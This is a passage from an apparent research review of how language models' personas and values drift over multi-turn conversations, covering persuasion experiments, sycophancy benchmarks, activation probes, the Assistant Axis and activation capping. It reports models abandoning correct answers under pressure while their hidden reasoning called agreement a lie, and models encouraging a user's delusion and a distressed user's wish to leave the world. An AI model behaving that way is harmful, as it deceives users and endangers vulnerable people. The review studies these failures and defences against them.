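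There is also direct evidence that much of the effect is role-play. When a reader tried to repeat Berczi and colleagues' experiment by putting 15 of the Hitler facts into a single message, Llama commented on the person the facts described instead of speaking as him. The researchers replied that they had seen the same thing and that personas produced by examples are "largely role-play". They added that the model still takes on the persona's characteristic behaviour, whether or not it treats this as role-play.

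In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-play changes what a model internally represents as true. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, then had the model speak as historical figures such as Darwin. In one condition, they did this by giving it up to 32 biographical questions and answers. The model adopted the figures' identities, but the probe still placed false beliefs of their time, such as the idea that light travels through an invisible ether, close to other false statements. The figures' own beliefs scored somewhat higher than falsehoods they would have rejected, so the examples had a small effect. Training a model on harmful advice changed the probe's scores much more.

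This supports the role-play reading for beliefs about facts. It tells us less about values, because a model can still represent facts accurately while playing a character who wants to rule the world. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

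## Experiments with persuasion, debate and reading

Researchers can also let a model write its own replies while someone argues with it or gives it something to read. They ask it the same question before and after the argument or reading.

### Ten rounds of discussion

Geng and colleagues did this with 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, which are requests that some models answer and others refuse. For the dilemmas, they took 39 principles from Michael Sandel's book *Justice* and had language models write new scenarios around them. In one scenario, street artists want to stage a loud protest against surveillance without waiting two weeks for a sound permit.

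After giving its view, the model talked to a model from another family for ten rounds. In a debate, each model argued for its own side. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change the other's mind using one technique: facts, moral values, social norms, empathy, or endorsements from respected figures. The researchers then repeated the question. They also asked what the model would do in a concrete situation, such as being a city official deciding on the artists' permit, and had another model judge which side the decision supported.

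| Model | View changed sides after debate | View changed sides after persuasion with facts | Action changed sides after debate | Action changed sides after persuasion with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 40.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 19.4% |

Claude's stated views were much steadier than GPT-5's, but the two models' actions changed about equally often. This may be because actions indicate views only roughly. In a task from the reading experiments, a model acting as a border officer turned away an applicant who had no documents. The judging model counted this as support for stricter immigration controls, although an officer of any political opinion might have followed the same rule.

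Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude. Stated views changed early and then levelled off, while actions kept changing over further rounds. The early change may have been sudden, but the shortest conversation had two rounds, so we can't tell whether the first argument was enough. Each answer was also a choice between two options, so any change in a single answer had to look like a jump.

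### What GPT-5's 54.7% counts

The 54.7% is the share of GPT-5's answers that changed sides after a debate. The models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, and GPT-5's ratings moved a net 29.2 points away from their original side on average. A 29-point move can take a rating from 60 to 31, which changes sides, or from 95 to 66, which doesn't, and people tend to see the first as the larger change.

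The two measures rank the techniques differently. Facts made GPT-5 change sides most often (72.7%) but moved its ratings by an average of only 29.4 points, about as much as debate did. Appeals to moral values made it change sides least often of the five techniques (60.8%) but moved its ratings the most (35.6 points on average). An average of 29 points could also mean that every rating moved moderately, or that a third of them moved almost the whole length of the scale.

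Geng and colleagues selected safety queries that one model accepted and another refused, and dilemmas on which the models took opposite sides. This gave the models something to argue about, but it probably also favoured questions on which at least one of them had no firm view, so the 54.7% is not an estimate of how much of GPT-5's outlook would change in ten rounds. Some of the movement may have been towards caution, since Claude often refused the safety queries and persuaded its partner that they might be harmful.

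A useful baseline would be how often GPT-5 changes sides when it answers twice with no discussion in between. After doing web research on political subjects, it changed only 1.7% of its political answers, so those answers are quite repeatable. Its answers to dilemmas written to have no obviously correct option may vary more.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on whether the models responded to reasons. GPT-OSS changed sides on 23% to 24% of questions whichever technique its partner used, so the kind of argument seems not to have mattered. Claude changed sides on 29.3% after appeals to empathy but on only 15.1% after endorsements. A better test would compare good arguments with deliberately bad ones for the same conclusion, because a model that responds to reasons should change sides less often after the bad ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether the changes lasted, because Geng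 and colleagues asked their questions straight after the discussion. They list persistence as a subject for future work.

### Reading without an opponent

A model's answers can also change when nobody argues with it. Geng and colleagues gave six models political texts of up to 80,000 words, half of them conservative and half progressive. Each model summarised a text and then answered 51 questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. Grok 4 changed sides on 27.2% of the questions, and the other models changed sides on 6.7% to 18.4%.

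The models' answers moved towards the politics of the text they read. Conservative texts moved them further, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and so had more room to move in the conservative direction. With two conservative texts, the shift generally kept increasing as the extract grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, which suggests that the effect built up gradually. With two progressive texts, the shift appeared early or not at all.

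To test whether the models were responding to particular arguments, the researchers blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. On a smaller set of ten subjects, Grok still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts without the 200 most relevant sentences. The researchers concluded that the framing of the whole text mattered more than its specific information. But the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 77% of Grok's answers, so either a few relevant sentences or the text without them could change most of its answers.

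Role-play could explain both results. The model was told to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document". After writing such a summary, a model may keep answering as the book's author would. Asking it separately for the author's view and its own would help distinguish role-play from agreement.

### A value score at every turn

Liscio and colleagues measured value expression after every reply, so their results show more about the timing of any shift. They used the probe described earlier, whose score A_t measures how far the model leans towards one value and away from its opposite. Gemma 4, another language model, played a user who wanted advice. In five scenarios, self-direction conflicted with security, such as when deciding whether to leave a stable job for freer but riskier work. In the other five, universalism conflicted with power, such as when deciding whether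 to share information that gives one's team an advantage. Three open models each played the assistant for ten turns, five times in each condition.

Without pressure, all three models leaned towards self-direction and universalism, with the stronger lean towards self-direction. When the user argued for power, the average score over the ten turns shifted from favouring universalism to favouring power. When the user argued for security, the average moved towards security but still favoured self-direction.

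The researchers also steered the assistant towards one of two values, either with instructions or by changing its activations, while the user argued for the other. The side that matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether that side was the user or the steering made little difference.

Early shifts often faded. In one condition, Llama-3.1-8B had a system prompt with instructions to favour power, and the user favoured power too. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, but by turn 7 it was leaning towards universalism again. The shift faded even though the pressure continued, which is hard to reconcile with a change that reinforces itself.

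Steering the activations produced less of this reversal but could make the text incoherent. Steering Llama-3.1-8B towards security lowered its coherence score from about 93 out of 100 to 28 as the model began repeating itself. The probe gives repetitive text an almost constant score, so anyone who didn't read the output could mistake this repetition for a firmly held value.

The most abrupt change came from Qwen3-14B, when its instructions favoured self-direction and the user favoured security. Its average score over 25 conversations was 2.10 after the first reply, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second, and stayed in that range. Qwen's score normally changes by about 1 between turns in a single conversation, but averaging should cancel out most of that noise, so the drop was probably real.

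The user's arguments were probably not the main cause, though. With no steering at all, Qwen's score still fell between the first turn and the last:

| What the user favoured | Change in Qwen's lean towards self-direction |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | −0.70 |
| Neither value in particular | −0.87 |
| Security | −1.18 |

All of these conversations opened with the same user message, so arguing for security added only about 0.31 to a fall that happened anyway. Perhaps the opening question prompts a strong statement about freedom, while later turns deal with rent and savings.

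### Values or topic

The probe may therefore have been partly measuring the conversation's topic. Its scores are based on the activations at the end of each reply, which depend on everything the user has written as well as on the reply. A user who talks about status and control for ten turns might raise the score for power even if the assistant keeps arguing against it. The probe's training data included texts that went against a value, so it should detect more than topic. But those were standalone texts, and Liscio and colleagues did not check the probe's scores for conversations against human judgement.

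The probe was also weakest on the pair of values where the models' average lean reversed, from universalism to power. Its scores for power had a rank correlation of only 0.24 to 0.30 with the labels in the test data, compared with about 0.75 for security. The reported reversal is therefore less certain than the finding that self-direction held up against security. A_t also doesn't show whether universalism fell or power rose, because it is the difference between their two scores.

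A direct check would keep the user's messages the same and replace the assistant's replies with ones that argue the opposite. If the score hardly changed, the probe would be measuring the topic. Until someone does this, the experiment can't show whether the models accepted the user's reasons, went along with the user, or merely discussed what the user raised.

### Giving way to a user who is wrong

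Compliance is easier to recognise when the user is mistaken. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when a user asked whether they were sure. Tests from 2025 applied more pressure. SycEval used a series of increasingly strong rebuttals, TRUTH DECAY used multiple-choice dialogues, and SYCON-Bench used free conversations of five turns.

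In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns. A language model plays a user who is sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. It answers each reply with a new argument, choosing among 23 kinds of fallacy and plain disagreement, and never concedes. In a second set of conversations, the user takes a stereotype for granted while asking for advice. A judging model scores each reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (states the user's claim as its own view). The conversation ends at the first 0, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse.

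| Model | False claims: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes: collapsed by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The figures for false claims include the 2% to 8% of questions that each model got wrong before the user objected. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own scores, though a human who labelled 100 replies agreed with it on 88.

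These rates can only rise with length, because a collapse at any point counts, so they don't by themselves show that pressure wears a model down. Claude collapsed on 42 of the 100 false claims in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 58 (34%) by turn 10, 8 of the remaining 38 (21%) by turn 15, and 4 of the last 30 (13%) in the final ten turns. This pattern suggests that Claude holds some positions more firmly than others and gives up the weak ones first. Gemini, by contrast, collapsed on 51 claims in the first five turns and 42 of the remaining 49 (86%) in the next five, either because the pressure built up or because the simulated user found better tactics.

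Some of the collapses look sudden. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek still fully held the correct position at turn 9 and gave it up at turn 12. The published averages also imply that, on false claims, the four commercial models averaged between about 2.6 and 3.1 in the turns before any collapse. A score of 3 means the model has made no substantive concession, so these averages leave little room for a long decline through scores of 2 and 1. They could still hide a decline over the last two or three turns.

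Most of this looks like compliance. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses that Tang and colleagues analysed. DeepSeek's reasoning about the traffic lights described agreement as a lie and included a plan to correct it, but the reply left the correction out. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with weakening, and models weakened after 44.3% of them. Each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have recovered.

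Another sign of compliance is that a model gives up answers it is certain of as readily as those it is unsure of. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sorted questions by how certain each model was of its correct answer, then had the user reply with a different answer. OLMo-2 always gave up even its most certain answers, and the released versions of Mistral and Llama-3.1 nearly always did. Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its most certain answers but nearly all of its least certain ones, which is closer to how someone weighing evidence would behave.

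Repeating an opinion also swayed small models, although repetition adds little evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three of them gave in more often when the user stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when the user stated it once. Disagreeing without proposing an answer had less effect on two of the three, changing 10.7% of Mistral-7B's answers and 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's. These two models seem to have responded more to the user's proposed answer than to the disagreement itself.

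Counting reversals misses some of what happens in these conversations. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* points out that a model that apologises but keeps its answer gets the same score as one that keeps its answer without apologising. *SPINE*'s 0-to-4 scale partly addresses this. But most of these tests concern facts, and a model that agrees that traffic lights weigh cars has not changed its priorities. The stereotype questions are closer to values, and all four commercial models gave way on them less often.

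### Distance, ownership and numbers

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, where no answer is simply correct. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 7. For seven of them, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly, so they could detect shifts too small to change the most likely answer.

Each model first received its own answer and an argument for a different one. When the suggested answer was one or two steps away, the models on average moved 30% to 50% of the way toward it. When it was four or more steps away, they moved only 7% to 24% of the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models, rated the arguments for quality without being told the distances, and differences in quality did not explain the result. The effect did not appear in a small test on 17 factual questions.

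This makes a single leap to a distant moral position look unlikely. But a persuader might move a model there in stages if each small concession becomes the starting point for the next argument. That would resemble what Ullmann-Margalit called drifting. Wang and Koch did not test such a sequence.

Next, they told the models that someone had already chosen an answer that the model did not prefer. GPT-4o switched to that answer in 91% of trials when the prompt attributed it to the model itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user, and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. A false claim about what a model said earlier could therefore change its answer, although the effect was much weaker in the five newer models.

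After a model switched answers, they also gave it an argument for its original answer to see whether it would switch back. GPT-4o kept its new answer in 26% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%, while the other five models were between 27% and 42%. So most models usually switched back. The prompt still contained the sentence about the earlier answer, which may have kept some models from doing so. The test used only one counter-argument and didn't measure whether the new answers would last over time.

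In their last experiment, a model heard three other copies of itself argue for positions the researchers had assigned. When two of the three disagreed with GPT-4o's original answer, the probability it gave that answer rose by 0.27. When all three disagreed, the probability fell by 0.15. Phi-4, a smaller model, shifted more gradually, with changes of +0.25, +0.18, −0.09 and −0.36 as the number of opponents rose from none to three. Some models therefore respond steeply to social pressure and others gradually. But these were separate discussions, and nobody reduced the pressure again, so they don't show the hysteresis of a true jump.

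### Essays about Putin

In the 2025 paper *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues tested whether writing an essay for a position would move GPT-4o's attitude towards it. People who write an essay for a view they don't hold often move towards that view, especially if they feel they chose to write it. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion.

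In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote an essay that was favourable to Vladimir Putin, unfavourable to him, or about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it that an unrelated task was starting, and asked it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four seven-point scales according to its true perceptions. In the first study, with 150 conversations, writing a favourable essay raised the ratings by 2.2 standard deviations compared with writing about the normal distribution, and writing an unfavourable one lowered them by 1.8.

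The change was abrupt, since a single essay moved the ratings by much more than they normally varied between conversations. Lehr and colleagues call the effects larger than those in human experiments, but that comparison can mislead because the effects are measured in standard deviations. In human experiments the standard deviation reflects differences between people, while here it reflects only how much one model's answers vary. That variation may be far smaller, in which case the same shift in ratings would produce a larger effect size.

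A second study, with 900 conversations, varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay. Others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. GPT-4o wrote the essay the researchers wanted in both cases, but the choice wording made the later shift larger, by 0.98 standard deviations for favourable essays and 0.25 for unfavourable ones. Differences in essay quality, as rated by another model, did not explain this. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o shows something that functions like a human sense of self.

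Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study and added conversations in which the user supplied the essay, so the model had done nothing that could conflict with its opinion. The ratings still moved in the direction of the essay. The researchers argue that any text in the context affects what follows, whoever wrote it, and that small changes in wording often have large effects on models for no psychological reason.

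In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also say that new data invalidate the letter's evidence. The letter does give a simpler explanation for the basic shift, and the original paper had allowed that ordinary context effects might explain part of it. But Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so their experiment doesn't explain why offering GPT-4o a choice made the shift larger.

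Wang and Koch found that GPT-4o gave far more weight to an answer when the prompt called it the model's own, so this model does respond to signs of ownership. That doesn't require a self, since a model could learn from human writing that people usually stand by what they have chosen to say. In the essay study, GPT-4o gave its ratings immediately after the essay, which was still in its context, so the study doesn't show whether the change lasts. It also concerns an attitude to one politician. To look for a change in values, a researcher could ask GPT-4o, after it writes the favourable essay, how it weighs order against liberty in countries the essay never mentioned.

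## Measurements inside the model during a conversation

A model's answers can change because it accepted an argument, went along with the user or played a role, and the answers alone don't show which. Researchers with access to the model's weights can also measure its activations during every reply, without asking it any questions. The most detailed of these measurements track how close the model stays to its trained Assistant persona.

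### Finding the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues published their study in January 2026 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML. They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers wrote system prompts for 275 roles, such as editor, jester and demon, and had each model answer questions in every role. Another language model judged whether each reply played the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the replies that did, to get one vector for each role. They computed the same average for replies in which the model played no role.

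They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. Each vector has thousands of entries, but just four directions accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The main direction had roles such as evaluator, consultant and analyst at one end, and ghost, hermit and bohemian at the other. Beckmann and Butlin note that the roles' positions along it correlate at more than 0.92 between the models.

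Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as

v = (average activations as the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors).

A reply's position on the axis is the dot product ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the model's average activation over the reply and v is the axis's direction, scaled to length one. A high value means the model is close to its usual Assistant state.

Steering the model along the axis changed which character it played. The researchers prompted Qwen to play an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

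The axis also seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered versions of Gemma and Llama that had only been pre-trained as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant made the models describe supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, more often and religious callings less often. Post-training therefore seems to select and adjust a kind of character the model had already learned from human writing.

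### Four kinds of conversation

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues simulated conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. For each kind, they invented five users, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and gave each user 20 topics, for a total of 100 conversations per kind. Each conversation lasted up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, and the model under study had no system prompt.

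The models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with code, and mostly did so when they helped with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. The models differed in smaller ways. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because users asked for a particular creative voice, and Llama moved furthest when the subject was AI's inner life.

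Anthropic, which supported the research through a fellowship programme, describes this drift as steady. But the published curves average up to 100 conversations at each turn, and such an average can fall smoothly even if every conversation shifts abruptly. Some therapy and philosophy conversations also started lower on a closely related axis, so part of the gap between the kinds of conversation existed at the first reply, before any drift could have built up.

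### The latest message or the whole history

Lu and colleagues then tested what moves a model along the axis. For each model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these vectors to predict the model's position in its next reply. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

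The model stayed near the Assistant after messages that asked for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions. Low positions followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what it experiences, requested a distinctive authorial voice or disclosed something painful.

A small example shows why these results suggest quick movement. Suppose a user sends one technical message, then three emotional ones, then two more technical ones. In one imaginary model, the position depends only on the latest message and is 10 if that message is technical and 4 if it is emotional. In another, each message shifts the previous position, down one point if the message is emotional and up one if it is technical.

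| Turn | User's message | Position if the latest message sets it | Position if it accumulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | technical | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | emotional | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | emotional | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | emotional | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | technical | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | technical | 10 | 9 |

In the accumulating model, the type of message predicts each change exactly but the position poorly. In the other model, it predicts the position exactly but not the change, because an emotional message moves the model six points at turn 2 but doesn't move it at turns 3 and 4. The real models were more like the second. If they work this way, they can leave or return to the Assistant's range in a single turn.

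The figure of 10% is also about the right size. Suppose the latest message accounts for a share R² of the variation in position, the rest is random, and the effects of consecutive messages correlate at ρ. The message should then account for

R²(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − R²ρ)]

of the variation in the change. With R² = 0.65, this is about 33% if consecutive messages are unrelated, but 10% if ρ is 0.55. A correlation of that size is plausible, since people usually stay on a subject for more than one message.

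However, slow accumulation can produce the same results if the user responds to the model. For example, if the model drifted by 0.1 plus some noise in every reply and the user grew more emotional in response, the tone of each user message would indicate how far the conversation had gone, and therefore the model's position. The tone wouldn't help predict the change in the next reply, because the average change would always be 0.1. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the earlier conversation.

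The regression also combined all four kinds of conversation. Coding conversations had higher positions on average, and a message about a software bug shows that the conversation is about coding, so some of the 53% to 77% may just reflect the topic. Running the same analysis on therapy conversations alone would be more informative. It would be even better to send one fixed message after many different histories and measure how much the positions still differed.

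### A question that outweighs the conversation

Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, came close to running that test, although they were studying something else. They built probes for four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At every turn, the researchers branched off a copy of the conversation in which the user asked the model to rate one state from 0 to 9. They compared the activations just before the model answered the rating question with those just before it answered the user's next message in the original conversation.

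The rating question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it by just as much, so the effect did not depend on asking about feelings.

Readings at consecutive turns of the original conversations had a median correlation of 0.50, but much of that probably came from the similarity between one real message and the next, rather than from a state that carried over. When the history was identical and only the latest message differed, the correlation was just 0.12. However, the rating question asked for a single digit, an odd request in the middle of a chat that may disturb the activations more than an ordinary change of subject would.

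The readings also changed over the ten turns, and the largest change seemed to come between the first and second. When Martorell and Bianchi left out the first turn, three of the four states still drifted, so these models showed a slower shift as well as an early one.

Interrupting a conversation to ask a model about its values may change the state that the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can't avoid this problem by trusting the model's own ratings. On average, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell over the ten turns, while the models' ratings of the same states rose.

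### Directions that reverse

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much more abrupt changes. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones, and then followed its scores through several conversations. They summarised the scores as a margin,

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

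where φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the true answer and a⁻ the false one. A negative margin means that the probe places the false answers on the "true" side.

In the simplest test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and two examples of reversed answers followed. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative within the next two turns. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both probes may have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers retrained the factual probe with opposite-day examples to keep it from reversing in this test.

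The new probe still reversed in longer conversations, but only on questions about the conversation's subject. After a conversation in which the model talked about its own consciousness, the probe's accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36%, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. After a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, its accuracy on that subject fell from 78% to zero. A real change in what the model treats as true would probably have affected more subjects.

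Three other results favour role-play as the explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings changed back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Conversations written by a different model had much the same effect as ones Gemma had taken part in, so Gemma didn't need to have produced the words itself. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model seemed to have taken the role.

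Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, some chosen because they were extreme, but showed that activations can reverse within a few turns and reverse again when the role changes. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter version, so larger models may be more prone to it.

### Measuring one trait at a time

The Assistant Axis reduces a persona to one number. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, each measure a single trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

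Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used the method to follow six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, in Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait they took these steps:

1. They generated five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 40 questions likely to bring it out.
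2. The model answered every question under every prompt, which made 400 replies. A judging model removed those that did not show the intended trait.
3. They averaged the activations over the replies on each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result is the persona vector v.
4. At each turn of a new conversation, they took the activations a at the last token of the user's message and computed the score s = (a·v)/‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v.

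The score is available before the model replies, so it can reveal a change that the reply's tone might hide. In a study of 246 people, those who saw the scores predicted and judged a chatbot's behaviour better than those who saw only the text. Scores that updated every turn helped more than a fixed display.

Karny and colleagues checked the scores by using system prompts to request each trait at levels from 1 to 10, and the scores followed the requested levels closely (R² of at least 0.90). Explicit requests are an easy case, so the check doesn't show that the scores stay accurate after twenty turns in which nobody has mentioned the trait. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are a reason to test this separately.

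### From position to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's distance from the Assistant predicts what it will do next. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns. After each opening, they asked 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, each in a separate copy of the conversation.

The further the opening reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model's next answer was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models still near the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers. But these correlations account for only 15% to 27% of the variation, so openings at the same distance often led to very different rates of harmful answers. The role prompt also stayed in the context and may have influenced both the reply's position and the harmful answers.

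The researchers also followed individual conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing, it moved away from the Assistant persona and began to encourage the delusion, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama gradually took on the role of a distressed user's companion and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

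These declines look slow, which seems to conflict with the finding about the latest message. Both could be true if the users' messages became steadily more intense and each reply matched the message before it. The declines could also reflect a real accumulation over the conversation, and a few case studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a third case, the user's opening message told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, and its position was low from the start. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while requests for ordinary explanations raised it, eventually back into the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused half the time, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

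The original instruction and the harmful replies were still in the context when the model returned to its good character. That counts against the strict form of the Waluigi argument, in which a good character can't return once a bad one has appeared. The model took several messages to return and only one to leave, but this isn't clear evidence of hysteresis, because an explicit order to play a criminal is much stronger pressure than a question about investing.

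### Holding the model in place

If a model's position on the axis helps cause its harmful answers, then preventing it from moving should reduce them. Lu and colleagues did this with a method they call activation capping, which changes the activations h at a layer according to

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, then min(2, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, then min(−2, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Ordinary steering pushes every reply, but capping changes only those that fall below the limit.

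The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in the replies they had used to map the roles, which was close to the Assistant's own average. They applied the cap at every token, in eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 pairs of a harmful question and a prompt assigning a persona likely to answer it. Without the cap, such prompts had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of question were asked alone.

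Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Both figures are relative, so a model that gave harmful answers 80% of the time would still do so more than 30% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the limit by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new ones.

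Capping is stronger evidence than the correlation because the prompts stayed the same and only the activations changed. The researchers also replayed the conversations about delusion and distress with the same user messages and the cap in place. Qwen then responded to the claims about its consciousness with appropriate caution, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour, though the harmful answers that remained under the cap must have other causes.

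None of the three models was among the most capable of its time, and the researchers switched off Qwen's option to reason at length before replying. It is unknown whether the same axis and cap would work in a current commercial assistant.

### Whether distance is a change of values

Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Distance therefore shows that the model has left its usual character, but not which character it has taken up or what values that character has. The probe that Liscio and colleagues used does score each value separately, although the scores may partly reflect the topic.

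The axis may partly measure manner rather than values. In a related analysis of 240 traits, Lu and colleagues found that the main direction ran from calm and methodical to edgy and temperamental in two of the models. A person can be calm or temperamental and still care most about fairness. Steering towards the Assistant also sometimes removed the menace from a reply without adding any moral judgement. In one example, Qwen was prompted to play the head of a human trafficking ring, and the user asked how it identified targets. After steering, it gave bland advice about recruiting job candidates and did not object to trafficking.

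A model's position on the axis also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. Their English version closely matched the original. But in each of the other 30 languages, Qwen's ordinary replies fell below the limit that Lu and colleagues had set for English, even without a role prompt or drift. Enforcing that limit would therefore alter normal replies in languages such as Swahili and Spanish.

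A user who switches from English to Spanish mid-chat could cause a sudden drop on the axis without any change in what the model treats as important. The shift between languages may still be harmful, since models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, and Qwen's default state was furthest from the English Assistant in those languages.

Straight-line distance may also be a poor measure. *PersonaManifold* (2026) mapped about 2,000 personas in three models and found that they lie on a curved surface, so straight-line distance can mismeasure how different two of them are. The error was largest for the personas where the path along the surface differed most from the straight line.

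A fall on the axis is therefore better evidence that the model's persona has changed than that its values have. In the therapy-like conversations, a model that promises to stay with a lonely user forever might be giving benevolence more weight than the Assistant does, and judging badly what would help. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how the model chooses between competing values at the same turns as its position on the axis, asking the questions in separate copies of the conversation so that they don't affect later turns.

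## Simulated long conversations and assigned characters

Researchers can simulate conversations much longer than most people have and repeat them hundreds of times. Many studies that use this method assign the model a character, such as a vampire or a student with attention problems, and check whether it stays in character. Some found that the model's portrayal weakened within a few exchanges, while another found that the models' values hardly changed.

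### How an assigned role fades

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study in which two chatbots with assigned personas talked to each other. Popular models of the time, such as LLaMA2-chat-70B, drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds. According to the researchers, this happened partly because the instructions at the start of a conversation get a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows.

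If the persona instructions take up 200 tokens, each round adds 400, and the model attends equally to every token, the instructions would get 33% of its attention after one round, 11% after four and 6% after eight. Real attention is not equal, but this kind of dilution is gradual. It would remove a persona at a single turn only if a small drop in attention to the instructions caused a large change in the model's behaviour.

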